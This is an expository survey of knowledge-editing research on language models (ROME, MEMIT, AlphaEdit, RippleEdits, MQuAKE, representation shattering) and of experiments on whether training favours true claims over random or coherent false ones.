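Knowledge editing changes what a language model says about a chosen fact. Its developers mainly wanted to correct outdated facts without retraining, but an edit also tests whether other facts in the model depend on the edited one. The changes that should follow in related facts are called ripple effects. An edit can go wrong because the model's facts are poorly connected or because the editing method is crude, and both problems can produce similar outputs.

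### Treating a matrix as a store of facts

Editing methods usually break a fact into a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Space Needle", "is located in" and "Seattle". Each layer of the model contains a small neural network, called a feed-forward network, with two weight matrices. The first turns the activations at a token into a longer list of numbers, the key. The second, W, multiplies the key to produce another list, the value, which the model adds to the activations at that token. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treat W as a lookup table. On this view, the key at the last token of "Space Needle" identifies the subject, and the value holds the facts the model has stored about it, including its city.

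"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" used a procedure called causal tracing to find which activations help a model recall a fact. The researchers ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and saved its activations. Then they added random noise to the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. They kept the noise but restored the saved activations at one token and one layer. Restoring a single state in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Feed-forward networks contributed much more to this recovery than attention did.

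ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the method they built on this finding, writes a new fact into W at one middle layer. It first finds the subject's key, k₁, by placing the subject's name after a set of short random texts and averaging the resulting keys. Next it finds a value, v₁, that produces the new answer. The weights stay fixed during this step, and gradient descent adjusts only the value until the model gives the new object a high probability. A penalty keeps the model's completions of "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones, so that the subject remains the same kind of thing. ROME then changes W so that k₁ retrieves v₁:

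Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k₁)ᵀ

Λ = (v₁ − Wk₁) / ((C⁻¹k₁)ᵀk₁)

Λ points from the value that k₁ currently retrieves to the one it should retrieve. C is the key covariance, a matrix that records how heavily ordinary text uses each direction among the keys. Multiplying by C⁻¹ steers the change towards directions that other keys use little. The effect on any other key k is

Ŵk = Wk + Λ(k₁ᵀC⁻¹k)

Every key therefore moves along the same vector, Λ, by an amount that depends on its overlap with the edited key.

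### An example in two dimensions

Suppose keys and values have two numbers each, and W and C are both the identity matrix, so every key retrieves itself. To make the key (1, 0) retrieve (0, 1), ROME computes Λ = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). The new matrix has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

The key (0.8, 0.6) has an overlap of 0.8 with the edited key, (1, 0), so the edit changes what it retrieves from (0.8, 0.6) to (0, 1.4). If (1, 0) is the key for the Space Needle and (0.8, 0.6) is the key for another Seattle landmark, the edit has damaged a fact that should have stayed the same. The key (0, 1) has no overlap with the edited key, so it still retrieves (0, 1). This is correct if (0, 1) is the key for an unrelated fact, but wrong if the model uses it to answer a question about which landmarks Seattle has, because that answer should have changed.

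Both failures occur because the edit spreads according to the overlap between keys, and nothing in the formula represents what one fact implies about another.

ROME does well on standard tests. Meng and colleagues applied it to CounterFact, a collection of false statements to which models initially assign low probability. After each edit, the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J assigned the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 99.9 per cent of cases, and in 99.1 per cent when the prompt was rephrased. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, the true answer was still more probable in 78.9 per cent of cases, compared with 83.0 per cent before editing. Some edits also affected text beyond the edited statement. After one that changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL generated text in which he collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister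 and invented the first vaccine. But the edits work in only one direction, the same asymmetry as the reversal curse. Changing a model's answers about the Space Needle doesn't change its answers about Seattle's iconic landmark, which takes a second edit.

### Editing many facts and protecting the rest

MEMIT extends ROME to thousands of facts at once. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, stack the keys to be edited into a matrix K₁ and compute a single change to W:

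Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

R is the gap between the wanted values and the current ones, and C₀ is the covariance of the existing keys, multiplied by a number that sets how much the old facts count. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) points out that ROME fits the new fact exactly, while MEMIT minimizes the combined error on new and old facts. If C₀ is the identity in the example above, MEMIT moves the output for (1, 0) only halfway, to (0.5, 0.5). MEMIT also divides each change among several layers, such as layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J.

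After 10,000 MEMIT edits, GPT-J recalled 96.7 per cent of the new facts, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 27.0 to 26.6 per cent. After 10,000 ROME edits made one after another, it recalled 21.0 per cent of the new facts, and its accuracy on unrelated facts was 0.9 per cent. However, randomly chosen facts are an easy test of damage because their keys are unlikely to overlap much with those of the edited facts. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that when MEMIT edited GPT-J one fact at a time, scores for neighbouring facts fell continuously as the edits accumulated.

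Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, try to prevent such damage with geometry. They collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀ and find the directions that these keys hardly use. A matrix P then projects any proposed change onto those directions alone, so that

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

and every preserved key retrieves the same value as before. In the example, protecting (0.8, 0.6) leaves only the direction (0.6, −0.8) for the edit. A change along it can still make (1, 0) retrieve (0, 1) while (0.8, 0.6) stays where it was. But the output for (0, 1), which ROME left alone, now moves to about (1.33, −0.33). (This leaves out a term in AlphaEdit that limits the size of the change.) Protecting both keys would leave no direction in which to make an edit. A real layer has thousands of directions, so there is far more room.

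After 2,000 sequential edits, LLaMA3 with 8 billion parameters had taken in 98.9 per cent of the new facts under AlphaEdit and 65.7 per cent under MEMIT. Its score on neighbouring facts fell from 89.5 before editing to 67.9 with AlphaEdit and 51.6 with MEMIT. AlphaEdit therefore preserves the model much better, although it still does some harm to keys outside its sample of 100,000 facts. It does not update the facts that follow from an edit, and if one of them is in the sample, AlphaEdit holds the edited layer's response to it fixed. Slocum and colleagues also found that the facts AlphaEdit implants have little belief depth.

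### Testing the implications of an edit

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests how editing one fact affects a model's answers about related facts. Suppose an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling. The model should also name Prince as that person's sibling, give the professions of Prince's siblings, name the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (who was Prince), and give the same answers about Prince Roger Nelson, his full name. It should still list his existing siblings and name the same mother. The benchmark contains questions of all six kinds. Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits and questions about facts that the model could recall beforehand, so missing knowledge can't explain the failures.

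They tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND, which uses a second network to turn training updates into more local edits. Average accuracy ranged from 38 to 66 per cent. Models carried an edit over to another name for the same subject with at least 86.8 per cent accuracy in every setting. The models did much worse on the edit's logical implications, especially for well-known subjects. With ROME on GPT-J, accuracy on these implications was 53.8 per cent for randomly chosen subjects but 5.5 per cent for popular ones.

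This contrast is about as close as editing studies come to comparing gravity with the golfer. A popular subject in the benchmark appears as the subject of about 115 facts in the Wikidata database, compared with about 13 for a random subject, so an edit to it should affect more of what the model knows. The implications of an edit fail more often for popular subjects, which fits the idea that a model isolates a claim when it contradicts many related facts. But the formula for ROME gives a simpler explanation. A subject with more connections has more keys that the edit would have to reach, and ROME is designed to change the output for only one of them.

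When an edit fails to update related facts, the model usually seems to lose its old answers about them too. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 wrong answers from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model after ROME edits. The model gave its original answer in only 20.5 per cent of them. In 45 per cent it avoided answering, for example by calling the answer unknown, and in the rest it named something wrong or produced unrelated text.

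The same models did much better when Cohen and colleagues left the weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". This method beat ROME by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX and by 29 points on LLaMA. The models could evidently work out many of the new fact's consequences when it was in the prompt.

ROME's accuracy on the benchmark increased with model size across six models from 345 million to 20 billion parameters. This is the most direct evidence from editing that knowledge is better connected in larger models, and a correct implication is harder to get by accident than a clean probe score. The evidence is not strong, though, because the models came from several families with different training data. Each model was also tested on a different set of questions, since the researchers dropped those it couldn't answer before the edit. On randomly chosen facts,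 ROME averaged 48.8 per cent with GPT-J, 48.7 with LLaMA and 58.3 with GPT-NeoX, the 20-billion-parameter model. When the new fact was given in the prompt instead, LLaMA was competitive with GPT-3, which has 25 times as many parameters.

### Chains of facts

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) focuses on questions that require a chain of two to four facts. One example asks for the city where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. The true chain goes from Andrew Stanton to Pixar to Emeryville. The edits make James Watt, who worked at the University of Glasgow, the creator of WALL-E and move the university to Beijing, so the answer should become Beijing. The table gives the results for GPT-J, with the old answers counted as correct before editing and the new ones afterwards. In the last column, the model wrote out its reasoning before answering.

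| Method | Edited facts recalled | Chain questions correct | Correct with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Finetuning of one layer | 46.9% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

MEMIT recalled more of the edited facts than ROME but was no better at chain questions, so recalling an edit is weak evidence that the model can use it. Written reasoning helped ROME most. It puts the middle of the chain into text, where the model can process the name "James Watt" as an ordinary subject. Zhong and colleagues did far better with a system that stores the edits outside the model, has the model break each question into smaller ones, and checks every answer against the store.

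The first row of the table shows that GPT-J failed on most of the chains even before anyone edited it. Zhong and colleagues had already removed every chain containing a fact that GPT-J couldn't recall, and they gave credit if the model answered any of three phrasings of a question. GPT-J was therefore poor at combining facts that it knew, whatever the faults of ROME.

Part of the remaining drop comes from the layer where ROME stores the edited fact. To answer a chain question in a single pass, a model has to identify the intermediate subject in one layer and look up the next fact about it in a later one. If ROME has put that next fact in an early layer, the model may have passed it by the time it identifies the subject. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) connects ROME's failures to this ordering and proposes inserting copies of the same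 fact into several layers. This raised accuracy on two-step questions by 15.5 percentage points, a 96 per cent increase, which implies a rise from about 16 to about 32 per cent. The model's underlying knowledge had not changed, so the gain shows that some of the original failure came from the editing method. However, the extra copies made the edits less specific and the text less natural. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) instead optimises the edited fact together with its neighbours.

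### Which answers move together

Overlap between keys describes one layer. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, used a measure that covers the weights more generally. The gradient of an answer's probability is a list that states, for every weight, how much a small increase in that weight would raise the probability. Qin and colleagues compare the gradients of two facts, x and y, by the cosine of the angle between them:

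GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(aₓ | qₓ), ∇P(a_y | q_y))

where q is a question and a its answer. A value near 1 means that the same changes to the weights would raise both probabilities, and a value near 0 means that the two answers depend on the weights in unrelated ways. The reason to expect ripple effects to follow this measure is easiest to see in ordinary training. A small step along the gradient for x changes the probability of y in proportion to the product of the two gradients.

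Qin and colleagues found that edits to GPT-2 XL and the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 carried over correctly to related facts more often when this similarity was high, with correlations of up to 0.85. The relationship held for both the ROME and MEMIT editing methods, but the study did not establish that high similarity causes edits to carry over.

Similar gradients do not always reflect a logical connection. After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, both models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The statement and its negation had very similar gradients, so raising the probability of "Syria" for one raised it for the other. Spurious links like this would make a belief graph denser without improving the model. Another common error was to answer "Syria" when asked about DiCaprio's language. ROME's key may contribute to this error because it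 identifies the subject but not the relation, so any sentence about DiCaprio will retrieve the altered value. In a model trained on Chinese and English, gradients for the same fact in the two languages had almost no similarity, and edits made in one language mostly failed to transfer to the other.

### Representation shattering

Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, invented a small world in which it is clear what should change after an edit. It has 2,048 entities arranged in three circles, each containing all the entities in its own random order. Each circle has eight relations, which link an entity to the neighbours one to four places away, clockwise or anticlockwise. If an entity's clockwise neighbour changes, other relations in the same circle should change too, but the other two circles should stay the same.

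The researchers trained a two-layer transformer on random walks through this world, written as alternating entities and relations. They left out some facts in one direction, so the network had to infer, for example, an anticlockwise neighbour from a clockwise one. They also tested it on pairs of relations it had not seen together. The network recalled 93.7 to 99.4 per cent of the facts it had seen, depending on the circle, and did equally well on the reversed ones. It scored 79.3 to 93.5 per cent on the new combinations.

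Nishi and colleagues then mapped the activations with a method that preserves distances along a curved surface. As training went on, the entities formed a ring in the order of the circle. The network had learned a world model in a fairly strict sense, because the geometry of its activations matched the relations and it correctly answered questions about facts that were not in its training data.

ROME edits damaged this structure even when they corrected a mistake. After an edit to a fact that the network had learned wrongly, recall fell by an average of about 22 percentage points. The researchers measured the distortion by computing the distance between the activations of every pair of entities, before the edit (D₀) and after it (D₁):

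R = ‖D₁ − D₀‖ / ‖D₀‖

The bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The measure is zero only if all the distances stay the same. Edits with greater distortion tended to lose more accuracy, and distortion accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in accuracy between edits (r² = 0.905). The breakdown of the ring representation is called shattering.

They replaced correct facts with false ones at different distances from the right answer to see how the damage depends on the falsehood. An edit of distance 1 names an entity one place away from the right one, and an edit of distance 4 names one four places away. The table shows the effects on the circle that contained the edited fact.

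| | Distance 1 | Distance 2 | Distance 3 | Distance 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, change in recall (points) | −1.5 | −67.0 | −77.1 | −77.9 |
| ROME, distortion | 1.80 | 21.93 | 26.22 | 27.90 |
| MEMIT, change in recall (points) | −1.6 | −58.0 | −67.0 | −68.7 |
| MEMIT, distortion | 1.89 | 8.58 | 9.32 | 8.78 |

Nishi and colleagues conclude that shattering grows with the distance of the edit. But their results look more like a threshold, with almost no damage at distance 1, a collapse at distance 2 and modest changes after that. AlphaEdit followed the same pattern and lost 63.5 points of recall at distance 4, even though it protects preserved keys.

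ROME damaged recall nearly as much in the other two circles, lowering it by 75.4 and 77.9 points at distance 4, even though an entity's place in one circle implies nothing about its place in another. The loss therefore came from the network storing logically independent facts in overlapping weights, where a large change to one fact disturbed the others, and not from what the false fact implied. Such overlap is likely in a network this small, which represented each of the 2,048 entities with only 24 numbers.

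The researchers also looked for the effect in models trained on ordinary text. Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, represents the months of the year as a ring. They used MEMIT to insert 36 false statements about the order of the months, such as "August is eight months after January", with errors of one, two or three months. As the error grew, the ring became more distorted and the model's score on a general reasoning test gradually declined. Larger errors also caused more distortion in Mamba, a 2.8-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. The effect was weaker for facts that don't form a circle. When they edited GPT-2 XL to place each of 25 European cities in another country, choosing the farthest country, as measured in the model's activations, caused only about 15 per cent more distortion on average than choosing the nearest. They did not compare different sizes of the same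 model.

In the experiment, a false fact that fit badly with a learned structure damaged it more than one that nearly fit, as the resistance prediction requires. But the structure did not keep the false fact out. The editing method inserted it anyway and damaged the structure in the process.

### One surprising text

Ordinary training can also push a new claim into answers where it doesn't belong. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained models on single passages from a set of 1,320, which ranged from plain facts to random words. Each passage ended in one of twelve keywords, each the name of a colour, place, job or food. The researchers included a passage in 20 to 40 consecutive training batches, then asked the model about other things. After learning a passage that said people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion,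 the model also described sand, polluted water and human skin as vermilion.

Sun and colleagues call this priming. They measure it by how many times more probable the keyword w becomes after other openings on the same theme, such as "The color of sand typically is":

S = E[P_after(w | opening) / P_before(w | opening)]

The best predictor of priming was the probability that the model gave the keyword in its original passage before training. Priming usually followed when this probability was below about 1 in 1,000, and there was very little when it was higher. The pattern appeared in three families of models (PaLM-2, Gemma and Llama) and in both sizes of PaLM-2 tested. Priming was much weaker when the question was about a different theme, such as countries or jobs. Two techniques, one that rewrites the passage and one that discards the largest weight updates, reduced priming by 50 to 95 per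 cent.

The finding goes against the simplest version of the resistance prediction, because passages with lower prior plausibility changed more of the model's other answers. This would be expected if improbable tokens cause larger corrections to the weights. The spread reflects shared vocabulary and themes, since the claim that people associate vermilion with joy implies nothing about the colour of sand. It is not evidence that models absorb such claims deeply, and there is no sign that the model inferred the claim's consequences.

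### Where a fact is, and what should change with it

ROME's designers chose which layer to edit by tracing where models recall facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing also shows where best to edit individual facts. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and found that many had their strongest trace outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit. They then used ROME to overwrite each fact at various layers. At layer 6, the usual choice, edits worked slightly less well for facts with a stronger trace there (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the two were hardly related. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results explained only another 0.1 per cent.

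Edits scored above 96 per cent of the maximum on average at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last. A successful edit therefore does not show that researchers have found and replaced the stored fact. It may have added a signal that overrides the old fact while leaving much of it intact elsewhere. Questions that use the old fact by another route would then get the old answer, and the missing ripple effects would be weak evidence of how the model had connected its knowledge before the edit. Hase and colleagues did find a relationship between tracing and editing when they changed the task to one that closely resembles tracing, but even then the choice of layer mattered much more.

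A second objection, this one to the tests, is that it is often unclear what a rational believer would conclude from a change, as the cheese moon example from Hase, Hofweber and colleagues showed. Nishi and colleagues illustrate this with an edit that gives Michael Jordan's 1998 award for most valuable player to Reggie Miller. A rational believer could conclude that Jordan's team never reached the finals or that Miller played for that team, or could draw neither conclusion.

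The benchmarks have to settle such questions by rule. In the DiCaprio example, Qin and colleagues count Arabic as his correct language after he becomes Syrian, but an American actor who changes his citizenship would still speak English. If Prince acquires a new sibling, the edit might change either sibling's mother, or they might be half-siblings. Some of the answers these tests mark as failures are therefore defensible. This affects implications that rest on ordinary expectations more than strictly logical ones. If one person is another's sibling, the reverse is true under any reading, and models did badly on questions of that kind too.

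### Separating the model from the tool

ROME's formula requires the edited key to retrieve the new value, whatever else the model has stored, so a conflict with other knowledge cannot stop the edit. The high success rates of ROME and AlphaEdit are therefore not evidence that models fail to resist false claims.

An edit's failure to update related facts is also weak evidence that a model's knowledge is unconnected. The small network in the shattering experiment had connected knowledge, since it could infer reversed facts it had never seen, yet edits to it also failed badly. A network can use links between facts when it learns and answers questions, but still not update related facts when someone later changes one weight matrix.

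This objection doesn't apply to some of the evidence, which doesn't depend on a particular tool. Before any edit, GPT-J couldn't answer most chain questions, although it knew each fact in the chain. Ordinary finetuning also produces the reversal curse. Models drew the right conclusions from a fact, and reversed a statement correctly, more often when the information was in the prompt than when it was in their weights. These results suggest that the models' stored knowledge was loosely connected, but the models whose weights researchers edited had at most 20 billion parameters, and most had fewer than 10 billion.

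Successful ripple effects deserve more weight than failed ones, because key overlap alone is unlikely to produce a correct answer about a different person or place. The rise in ROME's accuracy with model size therefore matters, even though the comparison between sizes is flawed. But even a cleaner comparison would measure only how far a change spreads to related facts after someone has forced it into the model. To find out whether connections between facts make a false claim harder to accept, researchers need to introduce the claim in a way that the model can fail to adopt, such as through text it learns from.

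## Does training itself favour true claims over false ones?

Language models learn from text that contains many errors as well as the facts they contradict, yet the models answer most ordinary factual questions correctly. The simplest explanation is that the true version of a claim is usually more common. Another possibility is that true claims are easier to learn because they are consistent with each other, so training filters out false ones even when both are equally common. If so, a model would have some protection against false claims while it learns, without being generally inclined to doubt. Researchers can test this by training small models from scratch on text that contains true and false versions of the same claims in known proportions.

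### The compression argument

A model that predicts text well can also compress it. If the model gives a token probability p, standard coding methods can store that token in about −log₂ p bits, so a token with a probability of one quarter takes about 2 bits. This is the training error in different units, so lowering the error also shortens the encoded text. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) builds on the minimum description length principle, which favours the shortest total description, counting both the model and the data encoded with its help.

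True claims should do well by this standard because many of them follow from the same causes. The law of gravity accounts for the orbital periods of all the planets, the tides and the paths of satellites, so a model that has learned the law needs little extra storage for each. Independent mistakes about the same things follow no common rule, so the model has to memorise them one by one.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, writes out the cost for a set of problems whose answers come from either a correct system, T₁, or an alternative, T₂:

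L = L(T₁) + L(T₂) + L({zᵢ}) + Σᵢ L(aᵢ | T_zᵢ)

The first two terms are the lengths of the two systems. The third is the number of bits needed to record which system produced each answer, and the last is the number needed to record the answers once the system is known. Suppose there are 5,000 wrong answers, each equally likely to take any of four forms. Recording the form takes 2 bits per answer, or 10,000 bits in total. If all the wrong answers follow one false rule instead, the model has to store that rule only once.

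The argument implies that training does not favour a true system over a false one that is equally short and consistent, because the false one is no harder to learn. An inverse cube law, for example, takes no longer to write down than an inverse square law.

The argument is also weak for truths that follow no pattern. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives the example that if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a model fresh from that training should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The facts of a golfer's career are more like birthdays than like the law of gravity. So are the facts in *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), a study of conflicting knowledge inside a model. Its training data contains biographies of 2,000 invented people and a second, contradictory biography for 1,000 of them. Neither version of where a person went to university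 is shorter or better connected than the other, so compression does not favour the one the researchers call true.

A preference for simple solutions can even favour a wrong one. In *Trapped by simplicity* (2026), transformers learned logical functions from examples with errors in the inputs. They reached near-optimal accuracy on equally noisy test data but failed on clean data, because a simpler, wrong solution scored about as well on the noisy examples as the right one.

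### How scattered errors cancel out

A model can be more accurate than its sources without favouring the truth. A setting called temperature controls how strongly a model favours its most probable tokens when generating text. At temperature 1 it picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities, and at 0 it always picks the most probable one. *Transcendence* (2024) proved that a model sampled at low temperature can outperform the single expert it was trained on if that expert makes mistakes uniformly at random.

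*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang et al., 2025) tested the idea with facts about a fictional world. The researchers simulated sources that each got a fixed share of the facts right and replaced the rest with random alternatives of the same type, such as one country for another. They finetuned GPT-2 on 10 million paragraphs from these sources. When trained on 100 sources that were each right about only 20 per cent of the facts, the model completed more than 80 per cent of the facts correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of its sources. The model had roughly reproduced the frequencies in its data, and the true answer was usually the most likely one because the wrong answers were spread across many alternatives.

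Misconceptions that many sources share don't cancel out like this. In a further experiment, Abreu and colleagues found that the model could still be accurate if it had enough sources and each wrote mainly about subjects it knew. This accuracy again depends on frequency, because people who hold a misconception about a subject write about it less often.

*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) reports a similar contrast in arithmetic. Models learning addition stayed accurate when up to 80 per cent of the training data had random wrong answers. Models trained on their own answers did worse than models trained on randomly corrupted answers of similar accuracy, because the self-generated errors followed a pattern.

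### Scoring the truth against every possible error

A preference for truth is hard to measure when errors are split among several forms. The usual measure is pair accuracy, which is how often a model gives the correct solution a higher probability than one wrong solution to the same problem. Suppose a problem appears in the training data equally often with its correct solution and with an error, and the error takes four equally likely forms. A model that only reproduces these frequencies gives 0.5 to the correct solution and 0.125 to each error. Its pair accuracy is therefore 100 per cent, even though it gives the correct solution no more probability than that solution's share of the data.

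Krestnikov avoids this by comparing the correct solution c to a problem q with all the wrong solutions e₁, e₂, … that the error-generating program could have produced:

share(q) = P(c | q) / [P(c | q) + Σⱼ P(eⱼ | q)]

In the example, the share is 0.5 / (0.5 + 4 × 0.125) = 0.5. A share clearly above one half means the model favours the truth more than its frequency alone would explain. The measure requires a complete list of possible errors, so most of the experiments use mathematics.

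The training texts were worked solutions to problems such as simplifying 3(2x + 5) − 4x, which gives 2x + 15. A random error replaces one step with a plausible miscalculation and might give 2x + 11. A coherent error applies the same false rule to every problem of that type, such as multiplying only the first term in the brackets, which here gives 2x + 5. In the main corpus, each of 5,000 problems appears once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In a second corpus, each problem has only one solution, with half of them correct.

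The table shows the results for four sizes of model, all trained from scratch. The figures are percentages.

| | 3.5M | 12M | 26M | 86M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors, main corpus: pair accuracy | 72 | 84 | 89 | 87 |
| Random errors, main corpus: share | 18.6 | 31.6 | 44.1 | 59.0 |
| Random errors, second corpus: share | 50.2 | 57.6 | 59.0 | 59.4 |
| Coherent errors, second corpus: share | 47.3 | 49.2 | 50.0 | 50.1 |

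At 86 million parameters, the correct solution's share against random errors was about 59 per cent in both corpora, 9 points more than expected from its frequency. Pair accuracy overstates this advantage about fourfold.

A model that hasn't yet learned the algebra spreads its probability over many wrong answers, and adding them all up lowers its share. The smaller models' very low shares on the main corpus therefore don't mean that they preferred errors. In one control, models trained only on correct solutions should have scored 100 per cent. The 86M model scored 99.7 per cent, but the 3.5M model scored only 64.1 per cent.

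Models showed no preference for the truth over a coherent false rule at any size. On the main corpus, they preferred the true solution in slightly under half of pairs, mostly because the false solutions were shorter and shorter strings tend to get higher probabilities. Krestnikov also replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs, using the same replacement for a given name throughout. The models preferred the original paragraph in only 46 to 49 per cent of pairs, so they didn't favour the original over a consistent substitution in ordinary prose either.

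Krestnikov found the same pattern in models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, tested on problems that were not in the training data. The truth's share was 54.5 to 56.8 per cent against random errors and 49.3 to 50.7 per cent against a coherent rule. Larger models in this range favoured the truth no more strongly than smaller ones. The comparison is limited because every model trained on the same amount of text, less than one full pass through the corpus, and larger models may need more.

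### Errors that the model can predict

In the most informative experiment, the list of possible errors stayed the same and only the way the corpus chose among them changed. The wrong answer to a multiplication problem was

a · b + T[s mod 10]

where T is a fixed table of ten offsets and s selects one of them. In the easiest version, s was the last digit of a number in the problem. If the table's entry for 7 were +4, for example, every wrong answer to a problem with a 7 in that position would be 4 too high. Harder versions added up the last digits of two or three numbers. In the hardest, the choice depended on the sum of all the numbers in the problem and drew on the full list of errors instead of the table. No model learned to predict it.

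| How the corpus chose the error | Truth's share, 474M | Truth's share, 3.08B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| From the sum of all the numbers | 54.8% | 54.6% |
| From three last digits | 48.8% | – |
| From two last digits | 49.2% | – |
| From one last digit | 43.4% | 43.7% |
| One coherent rule | 49.9% | 49.3% |

The truth's share was above one half when the model couldn't predict which error was coming. When the choice depended on one digit, the share was 43 to 45 per cent at all five sizes from 418M to 3.08B.

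Other results from the experiment make it doubtful that the models had come to prefer the false system. When Krestnikov compared the correct answer only with the error that the digit selected, the correct answer had 65.1 per cent of their combined probability at 474M. Together, the two figures imply that the correct answer had roughly 43 per cent of the total, the selected error 24 per cent and all the other errors 33 per cent. So the model had only partly learned how the corpus chose its errors, and no single error was more probable than the correct answer. The correct answer's share may have fallen because the model shifted towards the false system or because it became less sure of the multiplication itself. Krestnikov saved only the ratios between probabilities and deleted the trained models, so the data cannot show which explanation is right. The random and one-digit corpora also contained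 different problems.

### What remains of the compression argument

The November revision of Krestnikov's paper withdraws three stronger claims from the first version, from March 2026: that models favour the truth more strongly as the description of the false system gets longer, that coherent errors do better than the truth, and that the preference for truth exists at every model size.

Two experiments seemed to support the first of these claims, which was the most direct test of the compression argument, but in both the model was just getting worse at guessing which error would appear. A pairwise comparison counts that in favour of the truth. In one experiment, the corpus contained up to ten different false rules, with one chosen at random for each problem. With ten rules, the 3.5M model's pair accuracy reached 90.1 per cent, but the truth's share was 38.7 per cent, down from 47.9 with one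 rule. The other experiment used a false rule with 1, 4, 16 or 64 stored constants. As the number of constants increased, the 86M model's measured preference for the truth rose from 55.6 to 71.8 per cent when Krestnikov compared the truth only with the error in the corpus. The truth's share against all possible errors fell slightly, from 55.6 to 51.3 per cent.

The rule with one constant is also an exception to the finding about coherent errors. Although it is a single, consistent false rule, the truth's share against it was above one half at all four model sizes, from 62.6 per cent at 3.5M to 55.6 per cent at 86M. Even a model with no other knowledge evidently resists some consistent falsehoods, but Krestnikov leaves open which property of this rule explains the result.

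Compression is still a reasonable explanation for the difference between random and coherent errors, but these experiments don't measure it. An error that depends on one digit takes less capacity to store than a random one and is also easier to predict, so either property could explain the result. Both explanations imply that regular errors are harder to filter out than irregular ones.

### The effect of frequency

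When the false rule was consistent, the outcome depended on whether correct or false solutions were more common. Krestnikov varied the proportions for the 3.5M model. When 60 per cent of the solutions were false, it preferred the false solution in 72 per cent of pairs. This rose to 85 per cent when 70 per cent were false, and to 90 per cent when 80 per cent were. Splitting doesn't distort these figures because each problem has only one false solution. The figures also don't show that the model favoured the false rule for any reason beyond its frequency, since a model that copied the frequencies perfectly would prefer the more common solution in every pair.

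Correct solutions did better against random errors. When each problem appeared with one correct solution and four different random errors, the 86M model gave the correct solution a share of 36.1 per cent, compared with the 20 per cent expected from its frequency. This advantage over frequency was at least as large as with one error per problem.

Frequency also matters in models trained on real text. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that how often a fact appears in the training data strongly predicts whether a model can recall it. The relationship appeared early and grew stronger as training continued.

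### Truthfulness as a property of authors

An older explanation of how models tell true claims from popular ones is based on the source of the text. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) point out that truthful sources tend to share features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. A model can better predict text from many sources if it works out what kind of source it is reading. On their account, the model learns a truthful "persona", a cluster of sources with these features, and its answers are true or false depending on the persona it infers from the context.

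They tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. With a linear probe on Alpaca, an early model finetuned to follow instructions, they could predict somewhat better than chance whether an answer would be true before the model began to write it. Finetuning on true answers to some of the questions raised the proportion of true answers to unrelated questions from 39.0 to 74.4 per cent, and finetuning on false answers lowered it to 9.8 per cent. Finetuning on ordinary trivia didn't help. On a different collection of misconceptions, however, the improvement from true answers was only 5 points, well within the margin of error. Some of the larger gain may therefore come from patterns peculiar to TruthfulQA, where "no" is often the right answer.

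Joshi and colleagues also trained a small transformer from scratch on arithmetic. Every equation began with the name of the agent that had produced it, and every operator had a true and a false meaning. For example, an operator's true meaning might be addition, so that 3 and 2 gave 5, and its false meaning subtraction, so that they gave 1. In one corpus, some agents used the true meaning of every operator at least 80 per cent of the time, and others at most 20 per cent. In the other corpus, each agent was truthful about different operators.

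The model generalised truthfulness only when trained on the first corpus. If an agent had been truthful about three operators, the model predicted that the agent would also be truthful about a fourth, even though no training example showed that agent using it. With the second corpus, the model predicted that even the most truthful agent would use the fourth operator falsely, because the most similar agent in training did so. So a corpus can contain the true answer for every operator without giving the model a general notion of truthfulness.

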